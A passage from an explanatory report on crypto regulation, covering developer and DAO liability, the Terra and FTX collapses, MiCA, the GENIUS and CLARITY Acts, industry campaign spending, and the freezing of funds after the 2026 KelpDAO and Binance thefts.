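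Operators who hold customers' money have had much less success in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer that took customers' bitcoin into its own accounts. Somebody was clearly running a business in that case, and the only doubt was whether it was Sterlingov.

### The veil of decentralization

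Angela Walch, an American law professor, argued in *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019) that the word "decentralized" misleads lawmakers. It can describe a network of many computers, but people also hear it as a claim that nobody has much power over the system. She compared the effect to limited liability, which protects shareholders from their company's debts. A "veil of decentralization" similarly protects developers from responsibility, although no legislature granted that protection or attached duties to it.

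One of her examples came from Bitcoin. In September 2018 a few developers learned of a bug that could have let miners create bitcoin out of nothing. They disclosed only a less serious part of it until enough of the network had installed a fix. Secrecy was probably the right decision, because a full announcement would have told thieves how to exploit the bug. But a handful of people made that decision for everyone who owned bitcoin, a currency that supposedly had no one in charge.

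Walch suggested in another paper that the leading developers of public blockchains should owe their users fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a trustee owes. A company owned by Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, sued developers in England on a similar theory, seeking to make them restore its access to bitcoin worth billions of pounds. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the claim was arguable and should go to trial. The company dropped the suit before trial, after the High Court found in 2024 that Wright was not Bitcoin's inventor and had lied extensively.

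The case shows both the appeal and the danger of Walch's proposal. Volunteers who fix bugs in their spare time could face ruinous lawsuits from people they have never dealt with, and many would stop. They also cannot force anyone to install a repair. Walch's diagnosis is stronger than her remedy, because a court can look for the people with power without making every contributor a trustee. Orrick did roughly that when he asked who held Ooki's keys.

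Defenders of developers start with free speech. American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of expression since around 2000. Programmers use code to explain ideas to one another, and a government that could punish people for publishing it could suppress encryption, privacy tools or research it disliked. Defenders also argue that open-source developers give their software away and cannot know who will use it. If they had to answer for every user, only large companies would be able to publish anything powerful.

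The argument that code is speech is strong for someone who only publishes a mixer's code, but weaker for someone who also operates the website and shares in the fees. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court that covers New York agreed that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. Running a business is not speech just because the business uses published software.

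Most projects do some of both, and their developers withdraw from them in stages. A sensible test of liability would be based on what a person could still do at the time of the harm, what they knew and what they earned. That test would count against Kistner and clear an outside programmer who once corrected a line of Tornado Cash's code. Storm falls somewhere between them, which may be why his jury split.

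### Legal forms for DAOs

A DAO can avoid much of this uncertainty by registering. Wyoming passed the first American law for registering DAOs in 2021, treating them as a kind of limited liability company. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists similar laws in Tennessee and Utah. If bZx's members had registered their DAO in time, merely holding tokens would not have put their personal assets at risk. A Wyoming company must also name an agent in the state to receive legal papers, so nobody would have had to serve the DAO through a chat box.

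Wyoming's law went further and allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", with a smart contract formally in charge. Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argue that this confuses carrying out decisions with making them. Managing a company requires judgment, for example about whether to settle a lawsuit or whether a proposal cheats the minority, but a smart contract does only what its programmers arranged in advance. Suppose a DAO's contract pays any invoice that 51 percent of votes approve. The contract makes the payment, but the voters and whoever wrote the 51 percent rule are managing the DAO.

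The objection is sound, and Wyoming's original law partly reflected it. The law let an algorithmically managed DAO register only if people could update its smart contracts, so someone had to be able to change the software that supposedly managed the DAO. A program as fixed as Tornado Cash's pools would not have qualified. An AI agent that exercised real discretion would weaken the objection, but it would still have no money of its own to pay for a bad decision.

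In 2024 Wyoming added a new legal form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members, who may run it through votes on a blockchain. It may pay people for their work but cannot distribute profits as dividends. Voters at Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, chose this form in 2025.

Some projects refuse to register because it would give regulators and angry customers a name and an address, which bZx's founders had hoped to avoid. Registration also protects members only from the organization's debts, and they remain liable for their own acts. Kistner could have registered the DAO in Wyoming on the day of the handover and still have been liable for helping it to break the law.

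## From the collapse of FTX to crypto statutes, 2022 to 2026

Wyoming's laws let DAOs register, but legislators in Washington and Brussels worried more about customers' money. In May 2022 the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and investors lost about $40 billion. In November the exchange FTX went bankrupt, about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers. The European Union adopted a full set of crypto rules in 2023. The United States passed a law on stablecoins in 2025, but in September 2026 the Senate blocked a broader bill that much of the industry had sought for years.

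### Terra's redemption loop

A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency. Most issuers back each token they sell with a dollar or a safe investment worth a dollar. Do Kwon's company, Terraform Labs, designed TerraUSD to work without such a reserve. A program exchanged one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second token, and also made the opposite exchange. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna, sell the Luna and keep 2 cents. Her purchase helped push TerraUSD's price back up.

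This works only while somebody wants to buy the Luna. Suppose buyers value all the Luna in existence at $M$ dollars, however many tokens there are. Each redemption then spreads the same value over more tokens. After holders have redeemed $R$ dollars of TerraUSD in small steps,

$$\text{number of Luna} = \text{original number} \times e^{R/M}$$

and the price of one Luna has fallen by the same factor. If holders redeem $1 billion, the result depends heavily on $M$:

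| Value of all Luna | Number of Luna multiplies by | Price of Luna falls by |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.1 | about 10% |
| $1 billion | 2.7 | 63% |
| $100 million | 22,000 | more than 99.99% |

In a run, Terra moved down the rows of this table. Redemptions lowered the price of Luna, which frightened buyers and shrank $M$, so each redemption created more tokens than the one before.

In early May 2022, about 18 billion TerraUSD were in circulation. Many holders had bought them because Anchor, a lending program on Terra's blockchain, paid nearly 20 percent interest. After large withdrawals on 7 May, TerraUSD's price slipped below a dollar. Within about a week, the number of Luna rose from roughly 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and Luna's price fell from about $80 to a small fraction of a cent.

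Terra's supporters described it as money run by an algorithm, but people repeatedly intervened. A foundation that Kwon had set up spent most of its 80,000 or so bitcoin trying to hold the price. Luna also gave its holders votes over the blockchain, so once it was nearly worthless, anyone could have bought control for very little. The validators halted the chain to prevent that. A year earlier, when TerraUSD slipped in May 2021, Kwon had credited the algorithm with the recovery, although he had secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of it. He pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025, and a New York judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

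### FTX and the missing board

FTX was an ordinary company, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried and based in the Bahamas. A customer who deposited $1,000 got a line in FTX's private database and had to trust that the money was there. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX's software stopped other customers from borrowing more than their collateral could cover, but it contained an exemption that let Alameda's balance fall billions of dollars below zero. Alameda spent the customers' money on trades, start-up investments and loans to FTX executives.

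In early November 2022, CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report. John Ray, who took over the company and had earlier managed Enron after its collapse, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, managers approved payments with emojis in a chat program, and nobody had an accurate list of the bank accounts. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

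Defenders of decentralized systems cite FTX as evidence for their side. Its customers lost their money by trusting a man and his private books, and blockchains were supposed to make such trust unnecessary. The bankruptcy of Celsius, a crypto lender, a few months earlier also supports their case. Before filing, Celsius fully repaid its loans from Aave, Compound and another lending program to recover collateral worth more than the debts. Its ordinary depositors had only the company's promise to repay them, and a judge later ruled that the money in their interest-bearing accounts belonged to Celsius.

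This is a good argument about FTX and Celsius, but it does not cover Terra. Most of Terra's users stayed even though they could see that Anchor was paying out more interest than it earned, and knew that Terra's foundation had added about $450 million to Anchor's reserve in February 2022.

Two parts of FTX also did much better than the rest. LedgerX, an American crypto derivatives exchange supervised by the CFTC, had to keep customers' money separate from its own and remained solvent. FTX's Japanese subsidiary had a similar duty, which Japan had introduced after earlier thefts, and its customers could withdraw their money from February 2023. FTX had bought LedgerX the year before the collapse, so LedgerX's better record may partly reflect the habits of its staff. But these companies had the same owner as the rest of FTX in the same year, and the law protected their customers' money by keeping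 it out of his reach.

### Regulation by lawsuit

The SEC had been bringing cases since its 2017 report on The DAO. In 2020 it made the messaging company Telegram return more than $1.2 billion to buyers of a planned token, and that December it sued Ripple, a payments company, over its sales of the token XRP. Gary Gensler, who became the agency's chair in 2021, said that most tokens were securities and that the law was already clear. In June 2023, seven months after FTX failed, the SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States, for operating without registration.

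Critics called this regulation by enforcement, meaning that a company learned the rule when the agency sued it. Paul Atkins, who succeeded Gensler, repeats the charge against his own agency in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*. He says that the SEC's invitations to "come in and register" were disingenuous, because many of its rules date from the 1930s and suit companies that issue shares. The critics had a practical point, because a registered securities exchange can list only securities whose issuers have also registered, and a token with no company behind it has nobody to file the accounts. Coinbase asked the SEC to write new rules in July 2022. The agency refused, and in January 2025 an appeals court found that it had not properly explained why.

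Judges also disagreed about when selling a token counted as selling a security. In July 2023, a judge in New York ruled that Ripple had sold securities when it sold XRP directly to large investors, but not when it sold XRP on exchanges, where buyers could not know whom they were paying. Later that month, another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs.

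Gensler's supporters answered that the Howey test had been public since 1946 and the report on The DAO since 2017, and that a company asking for "clarity" usually wanted lighter rules. Judges mostly accepted that the securities laws could apply to tokens, and in 2024 one let most of the Coinbase case go forward. The critics therefore had a stronger argument about how to comply than about whether the law applied, though no appeals court settled the latter question. Donald Trump won the 2024 election with the industry's support, and the SEC dropped its suits against Coinbase and Binance in the first half of 2025.

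### The EU's rules

The European Union took a different route and wrote its rules in advance. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, in September 2020, almost two years before Terra collapsed. One of its main worries then was Facebook's plan to issue a currency of its own. The EU adopted the regulation in May 2023 and phased it in:

| Date | What began |
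|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | Duties of stablecoin issuers |
| 30 December 2024 | Duties of exchanges, custodians and issuers of other tokens |
| 1 July 2026 | Latest date by which firms already in business needed authorization |

Under MiCA, only a bank or a licensed electronic money firm may issue a stablecoin tied to a single currency. The issuer must hold safe assets against every token, keep at least 30 percent of those assets as bank deposits, and redeem tokens at face value whenever a holder asks, and it may not pay interest. TerraUSD could not have met these terms. An exchange must keep customers' assets separate from its own and may not use them for its own trading, which is the rule most relevant to FTX's collapse. A custodian that loses a customer's tokens through a hack or failure it could have prevented owes the customer their market value at the time of the loss.

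MiCA does not cover services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. It gives no precise test for this, so European authorities must decide whether anyone is running a service, as American courts had to in the Ooki and Tornado Cash cases.

### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, the first major American crypto statute, dealt only with stablecoins. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 in June 2025, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery, and Trump signed it on 18 July. It takes effect no later than January 2027.

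An issuer will need a federal or state license. It must back every dollar of tokens with a dollar in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets. Each month it must publish what it holds, an accounting firm must examine the figures, and the chief executive must certify them. If the issuer fails, token holders have priority over its other creditors. The issuer must also be technically able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it to.

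The monthly examinations address a failure of self-regulation. Tether, the largest issuer, had long told customers that dollars fully backed its tokens. In 2021 the CFTC fined it $41 million after finding that this had been true on only 27.6 percent of days in a 26-month sample. Investors who relied on the company's word could not tell when the tokens were fully backed.

A full reserve makes a run less likely but does not rule it out. In March 2023 Circle, the second-largest issuer, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve was at the failed Silicon Valley Bank. Its token fell to about 87 cents over a weekend and recovered only because the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

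The act also forbids issuers to pay interest. Banks wanted this ban because they feared losing deposits, but issuers also gain something from it. If safe investments yield 4 percent, an issuer keeps the $40 a year it earns on the $1,000 behind a customer's tokens. The ban does not clearly cover exchanges, and Coinbase receives a share of Circle's income and pays some customers "rewards" for holding Circle's token. This gap later caused trouble for the broader bill.

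### The CLARITY Act

The broader bill, the CLARITY Act, would have divided the rest of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. Under the version the House passed, the SEC would oversee a start-up's sale of tokens to fund a new blockchain, because the buyers are relying on the start-up's work. Once the blockchain was running and nobody controlled it, the token would count as a "digital commodity", and exchanges that traded it would register with the CFTC. At present the CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation when people buy and sell such tokens outright, but it cannot make the exchanges register. Its budget is also only about a sixth of the SEC's, which is one reason exchanges prefer it as a regulator and their critics do not.

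According to COIN360 (2026), the bill passed the House by 294 votes to 134 on 17 July 2025, with 78 Democrats in favor. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support, partly because a draft restricted rewards on stablecoins, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote. Two weeks later, as Schwartz (2026) reported, the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill with only Republican votes. The Banking Committee approved its part in May by 15 votes to 9.

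On 15 September the Senate rejected a motion to begin debating the bill, with 49 votes in favor and 50 against (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress*, 2026). Some reports that day wrongly said the bill had advanced. The motion needed 60 votes under Senate rules, and its success would not have passed the bill, as *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026) had pointed out in August. *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (CBS News, 2026) reports the same count and adds that every vote in favor came from a Republican, while four Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against.

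International Business Times' *The CLARITY Act Stalled In The Senate* (2026) gives a different tally, 50 to 49 in favor, and says that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, changed his vote for procedural reasons. A senator on the winning side may ask for a second vote, so supporters of a losing motion often have one of their own switch. Tillis's switch would turn 50 to 49 into 49 to 50, so the 50 to 49 tally is probably the count before he switched. By either count, the bill was at least ten votes short.

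Democrats objected to what they saw as loopholes and to the lack of strict limits on officials' crypto businesses, above all those of Trump's family. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican sponsor, said in November that new language closed a token loophole Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). By 1 December the Senate had not voted on the bill again. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start over.

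### Rules without a statute

The agencies had not waited for Congress. The SEC changed course in January 2025, and in March 2026 it published an interpretation of how the securities laws apply to tokens. On 18 August it proposed rules called Regulation Crypto Assets. One exemption would let a project raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and another would allow up to $75 million every year. The larger one would require financial statements, and an audit above certain amounts. The DAO's $150 million sale would have exceeded both limits. According to Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), the proposal would also override state registration requirements.

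The most important part is a safe harbor. If an issuer certifies that it has finished or stopped all the essential work it promised buyers, and meets some other conditions, the SEC would no longer treat the token as part of an investment contract. This follows from the Howey test, since buyers cannot be relying on the efforts of an issuer that has stopped making any. But the issuer itself does the certifying, and Slock.it, which insisted in 2016 that it did not run The DAO, might have sincerely signed such a statement. The safe harbor would give developers a version of Walch's "veil of decentralization" by regulation, although with duties attached.

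Two days after the Senate vote, the SEC temporarily allowed certain platforms to trade tokenized securities, which are conventional investments, such as shares, in the form of blockchain tokens. Atkins has since said the staff should turn to permanent rules (CoinLab, *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities*, 2026). The CFTC had already planned to write its own rules whatever Congress did. In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two of its crypto measures, arguing that they would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026).

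The public had until 20 October to comment on the August proposal. A later commission could repeal whatever this one adopts, as Atkins acknowledged when he called legislation "indispensable" to protect the work from "a future rogue regulator".

### Why the industry asked for a law

That fear of reversal explains much of the industry's shift toward wanting legislation. Crypto's early enthusiasts wanted rules that no official could alter. By 2023 the largest companies were running exchanges with offices, employees and tens of millions of customers, and a new SEC chair could threaten their main business. A statute is the hardest kind of official rule to change. When the SEC published its August proposal, the Blockchain Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed it but also asked for "a durable statutory framework" (*Statement on SEC’s Release of Reg Crypto*, 2026).

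A law also brings in customers, because compliance departments at banks and pension funds will not approve a product whose legal status depends on a pending lawsuit. A federal law can replace the separate requirements of fifty states. People in the industry could want a law for these reasons without having concluded that "code is law" was wrong. Exchanges had never relied on that idea much, because they hold their customers' money and always had someone a court could summon.

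Crypto companies spent money on elections to get the law they wanted. They did this mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. By August 2024, crypto companies had put more than $119 million into that year's elections, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024). Coinbase gave about $50.5 million and Ripple gave $49 million, and the SEC was suing both. Coinbase also gave $500,000 to each of the four big super PACs that help the two parties win the House and Senate. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had said on a panel that "money moves the needle," as quoted by Fortune (2024).

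### What Fairshake bought

The largest target in both elections was Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter rules.

| Race | Crypto groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate, 2024 | $40.1 million by late September for Bernie Moreno | Moreno beat Brown |
| Ohio Senate, 2026 | More than $40 million for Jon Husted and $24 million against Brown | Brown won |
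| Nebraska Senate, 2026 | About $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Pete Ricketts, an ally, kept his seat |
| Illinois Senate primary, 2026 | About $10 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won, and took the seat in November |
| Wisconsin's 1st House district, 2026 | Nearly $2 million for Bryan Steil and against his opponent | Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost |

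The 2024 figure for Ohio comes from Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). Most of the 2026 figures come from *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* by Grigera Naón (2026), who puts the groups' total for that year at more than $170 million. In *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, Lang and Price (2026) report that the industry spent about $200 million on the midterms and roughly half a billion dollars on the two elections together.

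Fairshake's spending achieved the most in the 2024 elections. It claimed credit for Brown's defeat, and dozens of the candidates it had supported were in Congress when the GENIUS Act passed. The money may have mattered less in Ohio than Fairshake implied, since Trump carried the state by 11 points that year and Brown, who lost by less than 4, might well have lost anyway. But even without proof that the money defeated Brown, the possibility of Fairshake spending $40 million in a senator's own state could influence her vote.

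In 2026 that threat lost some of its force. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026), a persistent critic of the industry, sorted the races by how close they were, a method that is easy to follow. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It did better in primaries, where few people vote and advertising has more effect. Of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million supported winners.

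Campaign spending did not get the CLARITY Act through the Senate. With 53 seats, the Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and they got none. Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans in this election, $30 million supporting Democrats and another $36 million opposing Democrats. Some of that went to Democratic primaries, but it was still an odd way to seek Democratic votes. Coinbase had also delayed the bill in January by objecting to a limit on its rewards, which it considered worse than the existing uncertainty.

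### Two explanations for the new rules

The explanation that regulation came because crypto failed to govern itself fits the content of the new laws better than their timing. MiCA and the GENIUS Act both require stablecoin issuers to hold full reserves, which Terra lacked and Tether falsely claimed to have. MiCA also prohibits exchanges from using customers' assets for their own purposes, as FTX did. But the EU proposed MiCA before Terra or FTX collapsed. Congress held hearings on FTX within weeks of its collapse, then took more than two and a half years to pass the GENIUS Act, which does not deal with exchanges. As of December 2026, there is still no federal statute written to protect customers of American exchanges from another FTX.

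The other explanation is that the industry obtained rules that suit it. The American timing fits this explanation better, because the GENIUS Act passed soon after an election in which crypto companies were among the biggest corporate spenders. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, praised its "light-touch approach". Reserve requirements cost little to a company like Circle, which already kept reserves, and they burden competitors that do not. Atkins describes his approach at the SEC as "minimum effective dose, maximum freedom to build", and the agency's exemptions and safe harbor are close to what the industry had requested for years.

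Stablecoin issuers' duty to hold a dollar for every token protects customers regardless of who lobbied for it, and the ban on paying interest was a victory for banks over crypto firms. So the collapses seem to be the best explanation for what the stablecoin laws require. Lobbying explains more about which laws Congress took up first and which agency the industry hoped would supervise it. The argument that industry shaped a measure is strongest when the measure relaxes a duty without replacing it with a comparable one. The GENIUS Act does fairly well by that standard. The SEC's safe harbor is more doubtful, and much depends on whether anyone checks an issuer's claim that it has stopped running its project.

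## The KelpDAO and Binance thefts, 2026: who can freeze stolen money

Two thefts in 2026 showed that stablecoin issuers and others can freeze a good deal of stolen crypto even before the GENIUS Act takes effect. Investigators attribute both to North Korea. In April, hackers took about $292 million from the KelpDAO project, and a committee moved about a quarter of that value out of their reach. On 29 October, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance in the largest crypto theft on record. Stablecoin issuers and the same committee froze about $2.7 billion within hours. Another $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

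### Moving ether without the thief's key

KelpDAO takes customers' ether, earns rewards on it and gives them a token called rsETH in return. On 18 April, hackers tricked its bridge, the software that moves rsETH between blockchains, into releasing about 116,500 tokens with nothing backing them. They used rsETH as collateral to borrow more than 82,600 ether, worth about $195 million, from lenders on Aave, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

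Some of the ether went to Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum and makes transactions cheaper. Arbitrum receives instructions from Ethereum through a contract called the inbox. The twelve members of its Security Council, whom token holders elect, can change that contract in an emergency. Their own report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes what they did in a single Ethereum transaction:

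1. They added a function to the inbox that let a message name any address as its sender.
2. They sent a message in the name of the thief's address, ordering Arbitrum to transfer 30,766 ether to a holding address.
3. They restored the original inbox.

The thief still had the private key to the old address, but that address no longer held any ether. Under the DAO's rules, only a vote of its token holders can release the ether from the holding address.

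The freeze must have happened late on 20 April, the date given in DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The council's report gives 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but news outlets were already covering the freeze earlier that day. Blockchains keep time in UTC, in which it was already 21 April, and the report seems to have combined the UTC date with the Eastern time.

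The DAO's constitution lets nine of the council's twelve members make any software upgrade without delay in a security emergency. Its example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability that could compromise the chain. The failure in April was in KelpDAO's bridge, while Arbitrum had no such vulnerability and was processing the thief's transactions correctly. The council therefore relied on a broad reading of "emergency", which the text does not clearly rule out.

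Arbitrum said that the council had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity", as quoted in The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. Arbitrum did not say that the authorities had requested the freeze, although one commenter on its forum read the statement that way. Griff Green, a council member who had helped rescue The DAO's money in 2016, said that the members spent "countless hours" on the technical, practical, ethical and political questions. Nine members voted in favor, the minimum needed to freeze the ether.

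### North Korea's creditors

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO to release the ether to a fund for holders of rsETH. In a preliminary vote, about 91 percent of votes were in favor and almost all the rest were abstentions. But by then another group had claimed the money.

American courts had awarded families of victims of North Korean terrorism more than $877 million, which North Korea has never paid. Federal law lets such creditors collect from property that belongs to the foreign state or its agencies, as index.vn's *North Korea terrorism creditors move to seize Arbitrum frozen Kelp DAO ETH* explains. The families argued that the hackers were a North Korean agency and that the frozen ether was therefore North Korea's. On 1 May a court order stopped the DAO from moving it. The court papers classified the DAO as a general partnership,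 a theory bZx's customers had also used.

An obvious objection is that a thief does not own what he steals. This applies more clearly to the rsETH than to the ether, which the hackers had borrowed from Aave by fraud. Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the DAO to send the ether to the company Aave LLC without breaching the order, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Granted Liability Reprieve in North Korea Asset Forfeiture Case*. But Aave LLC had to obey the order as though the creditors had served it directly, and the court left open whether the creditors could collect, The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports. The DAO's binding vote on these terms ran until 28 May, according to the forum's roundup for *26 May, 2026* (2026).

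The creditors could not have collected anything from a wallet that only the hackers controlled. Once the council moved the ether, a New York court could restrain it, and the DAO's voters began to worry about being sued. A court might treat delegates as partners, and in the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, one participant asked whether the DAO's insurance would protect them as well as it protected the foundation and the council.

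### The argument over the freeze

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, defended the council, saying, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact." Capozzalo and Russo (2026), in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, set out the other arguments in its defense: the money was on its way to a sanctioned government, the council left ordinary users alone, and it could not spend the ether without a vote.

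The last point describes only the rules, because the council could technically have used the same trick to move the ether out of the holding address. Robby Greenfield, a forum commenter, supported the freeze but made a similar objection. The function for impersonating an address existed only for a moment, but the council can add it again for any purpose whenever nine members agree.

Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, said that a chain on which a council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". Gabriel Shapiro, the lawyer who had praised Ethereum's 2016 fork, said that freezing funds to undo a hack calls into question the whole idea of finance without middlemen. His two positions can be reconciled, because miners could refuse the fork but nobody on Arbitrum could refuse the council's upgrade.

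Capozzalo and Russo wanted the rules settled in advance. They suggested that networks with and without such a council coexist, so that users could choose. A council should act only on published triggers, such as evidence tying the funds to someone under sanctions. The DAO would have to approve each freeze within a fixed time, or the freeze would end automatically.

Published triggers would be a clear improvement, though this one would give a lot of influence to the officials who write sanctions lists and the private firms that trace funds. Ending the freeze automatically is riskier, because DAOs often struggle to reach a quorum. If too few members voted on a theft like KelpDAO's, the software would return $70 million to the hackers. A safer default would keep the money frozen and send the decision to an arbitrator or a court.

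The council also does less controversial work. In May it repaired a flaw in the contracts that carry out the DAO's decisions, according to another report titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). No money was at risk, and the members took almost three days to review and complete the repair. This flaw is much closer to the constitution's example of a critical vulnerability, and most people would want a network that can fix such flaws quickly.

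### The first hours of the Binance theft

The hackers apparently entered Binance's systems through an engineer's laptop and other weak points and got valid approvals for withdrawals, although the company found no sign that they had stolen its private keys (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*). They took most of the money in about 20 minutes.

A stablecoin issuer can stop stolen tokens because its smart contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and refuses any transfer from them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the order of events from a report by TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency:

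| Time (UTC) | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05, 29 October | Hackers | The main withdrawals began |
| 21:01 | Tether | Froze $971 million of its token USDT in the hackers' main wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle | Froze $823 million of its token USDC |
| 22:01 | Ripple | Froze $40.5 million of its stablecoin |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | Froze $27.8 million of its stablecoin |
| 00:08, 30 October | Arbitrum's Security Council | Moved about $30 million in ether and Arbitrum's token, ARB |

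Tether and Circle together froze almost $1.8 billion within an hour of the first withdrawals. Tether later froze more, for a total of about $1.77 billion. In October, the council used the same method as in April and froze less than half a percent of what the hackers took.

Ripple froze its stablecoin but could not freeze 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, because XRP has no block list. The hackers also held more than 420,000 ether (about $980 million at roughly $2,330 each) and 18,270 bitcoin (about $1.4 billion at roughly $77,000 each). The ether and bitcoin together make up TRM's figure of $2.4 billion.

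The type of asset stolen therefore mattered as much as the speed of the response. When North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of it was ether, and weeks later companies had frozen only about $43 million, or 3 percent. In the Binance theft, the frozen share was 42 percent by TRM's count.

### Paying to escape the freeze

Before Tether acted, the hackers put about 325 million USDT into a wallet and exchanged it for ether over roughly 20 minutes. The crypto research regulation lab (2026), in *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack*, calls the loss on this trade the price of moving money beyond an issuer's ability to freeze it. The ether was worth about $285 million, so the loss was

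$$\frac{325 - 285}{325} = \frac{40}{325} \approx 12.3\%$$

Calculating from the number of coins gives much the same answer. The hackers received about 122,300 ether, so they paid about $2,657 each when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350 per coin.

To see when such a trade makes sense, suppose the hackers thought that Tether would freeze the tokens with probability $p$. Keeping them would be worth $325(1-p)$ million dollars on average, and swapping them would bring in 285 million. Swapping is better if

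$$325\,(1-p) < 285, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 12.3\%$$

Since they made the trade, the hackers seem to have put the risk of a freeze above about one in eight. They probably put it much higher, because Tether had frozen stolen tokens many times before. In that case they would have been willing to pay far more than the 12 percent the market charged.

Escaping a freeze also doesn't explain the whole loss. Anyone who sells $325 million of anything in 20 minutes gets a bad price. The lab also points out that some buyers may have wanted a discount for the risk of receiving stolen tokens. Isolating the cost of escape would require comparing the trade with an equally large and hurried sale by someone with nothing to hide.

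In another transaction, the hackers deposited 60 million USDT with Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth about $46 million. If they never repay the loan, they will have given up $60 million for $46 million, a loss of 23 percent. Aave froze the markets involved after the hackers borrowed the ether.

The swap also explains only about an eighth of the $2.4 billion that nobody could freeze. More than half was bitcoin that the hackers had taken directly from Binance, so they paid nothing to put it out of reach.

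Bitquery, another analysis firm, estimated that the hackers lost a total of about $119 million to bad prices. Traders and bots that profit from price differences received about half of this. The firms that filled the hackers' orders kept only $6.7 million. TRM argues that checking addresses in real time could have warned these firms that the money was stolen. It is unclear whether the law required them to check, and whether this varies among the countries where they operate.

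### From frozen to returned

Circle can stop a wallet from sending USDC, but it cannot take the tokens out. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) reports that on 23 November American prosecutors asked a court in Washington to order the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC at 36 addresses. If the court agrees, Circle will leave the frozen tokens where they are and issue new ones to the government. The United States would then own the money, and Binance would still have to get it from the government.

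Binance also went to court in Abu Dhabi, where it has regulated companies, and obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unidentified thieves. According to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, Binance can serve the order through the blockchain and keeps a list of 26,000 linked addresses that it can update. On 1 December the court gave holders of frozen assets six weeks to hand them over, to be kept separate while the parties litigate ownership (Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026)).

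Binance's customers did not have to wait for either court, because the company promised to cover their losses. By early November it said it had replaced about 95 percent of the missing assets, using an emergency fund and its own money. This promise was not deposit insurance, and it worked because Binance could afford to keep it.

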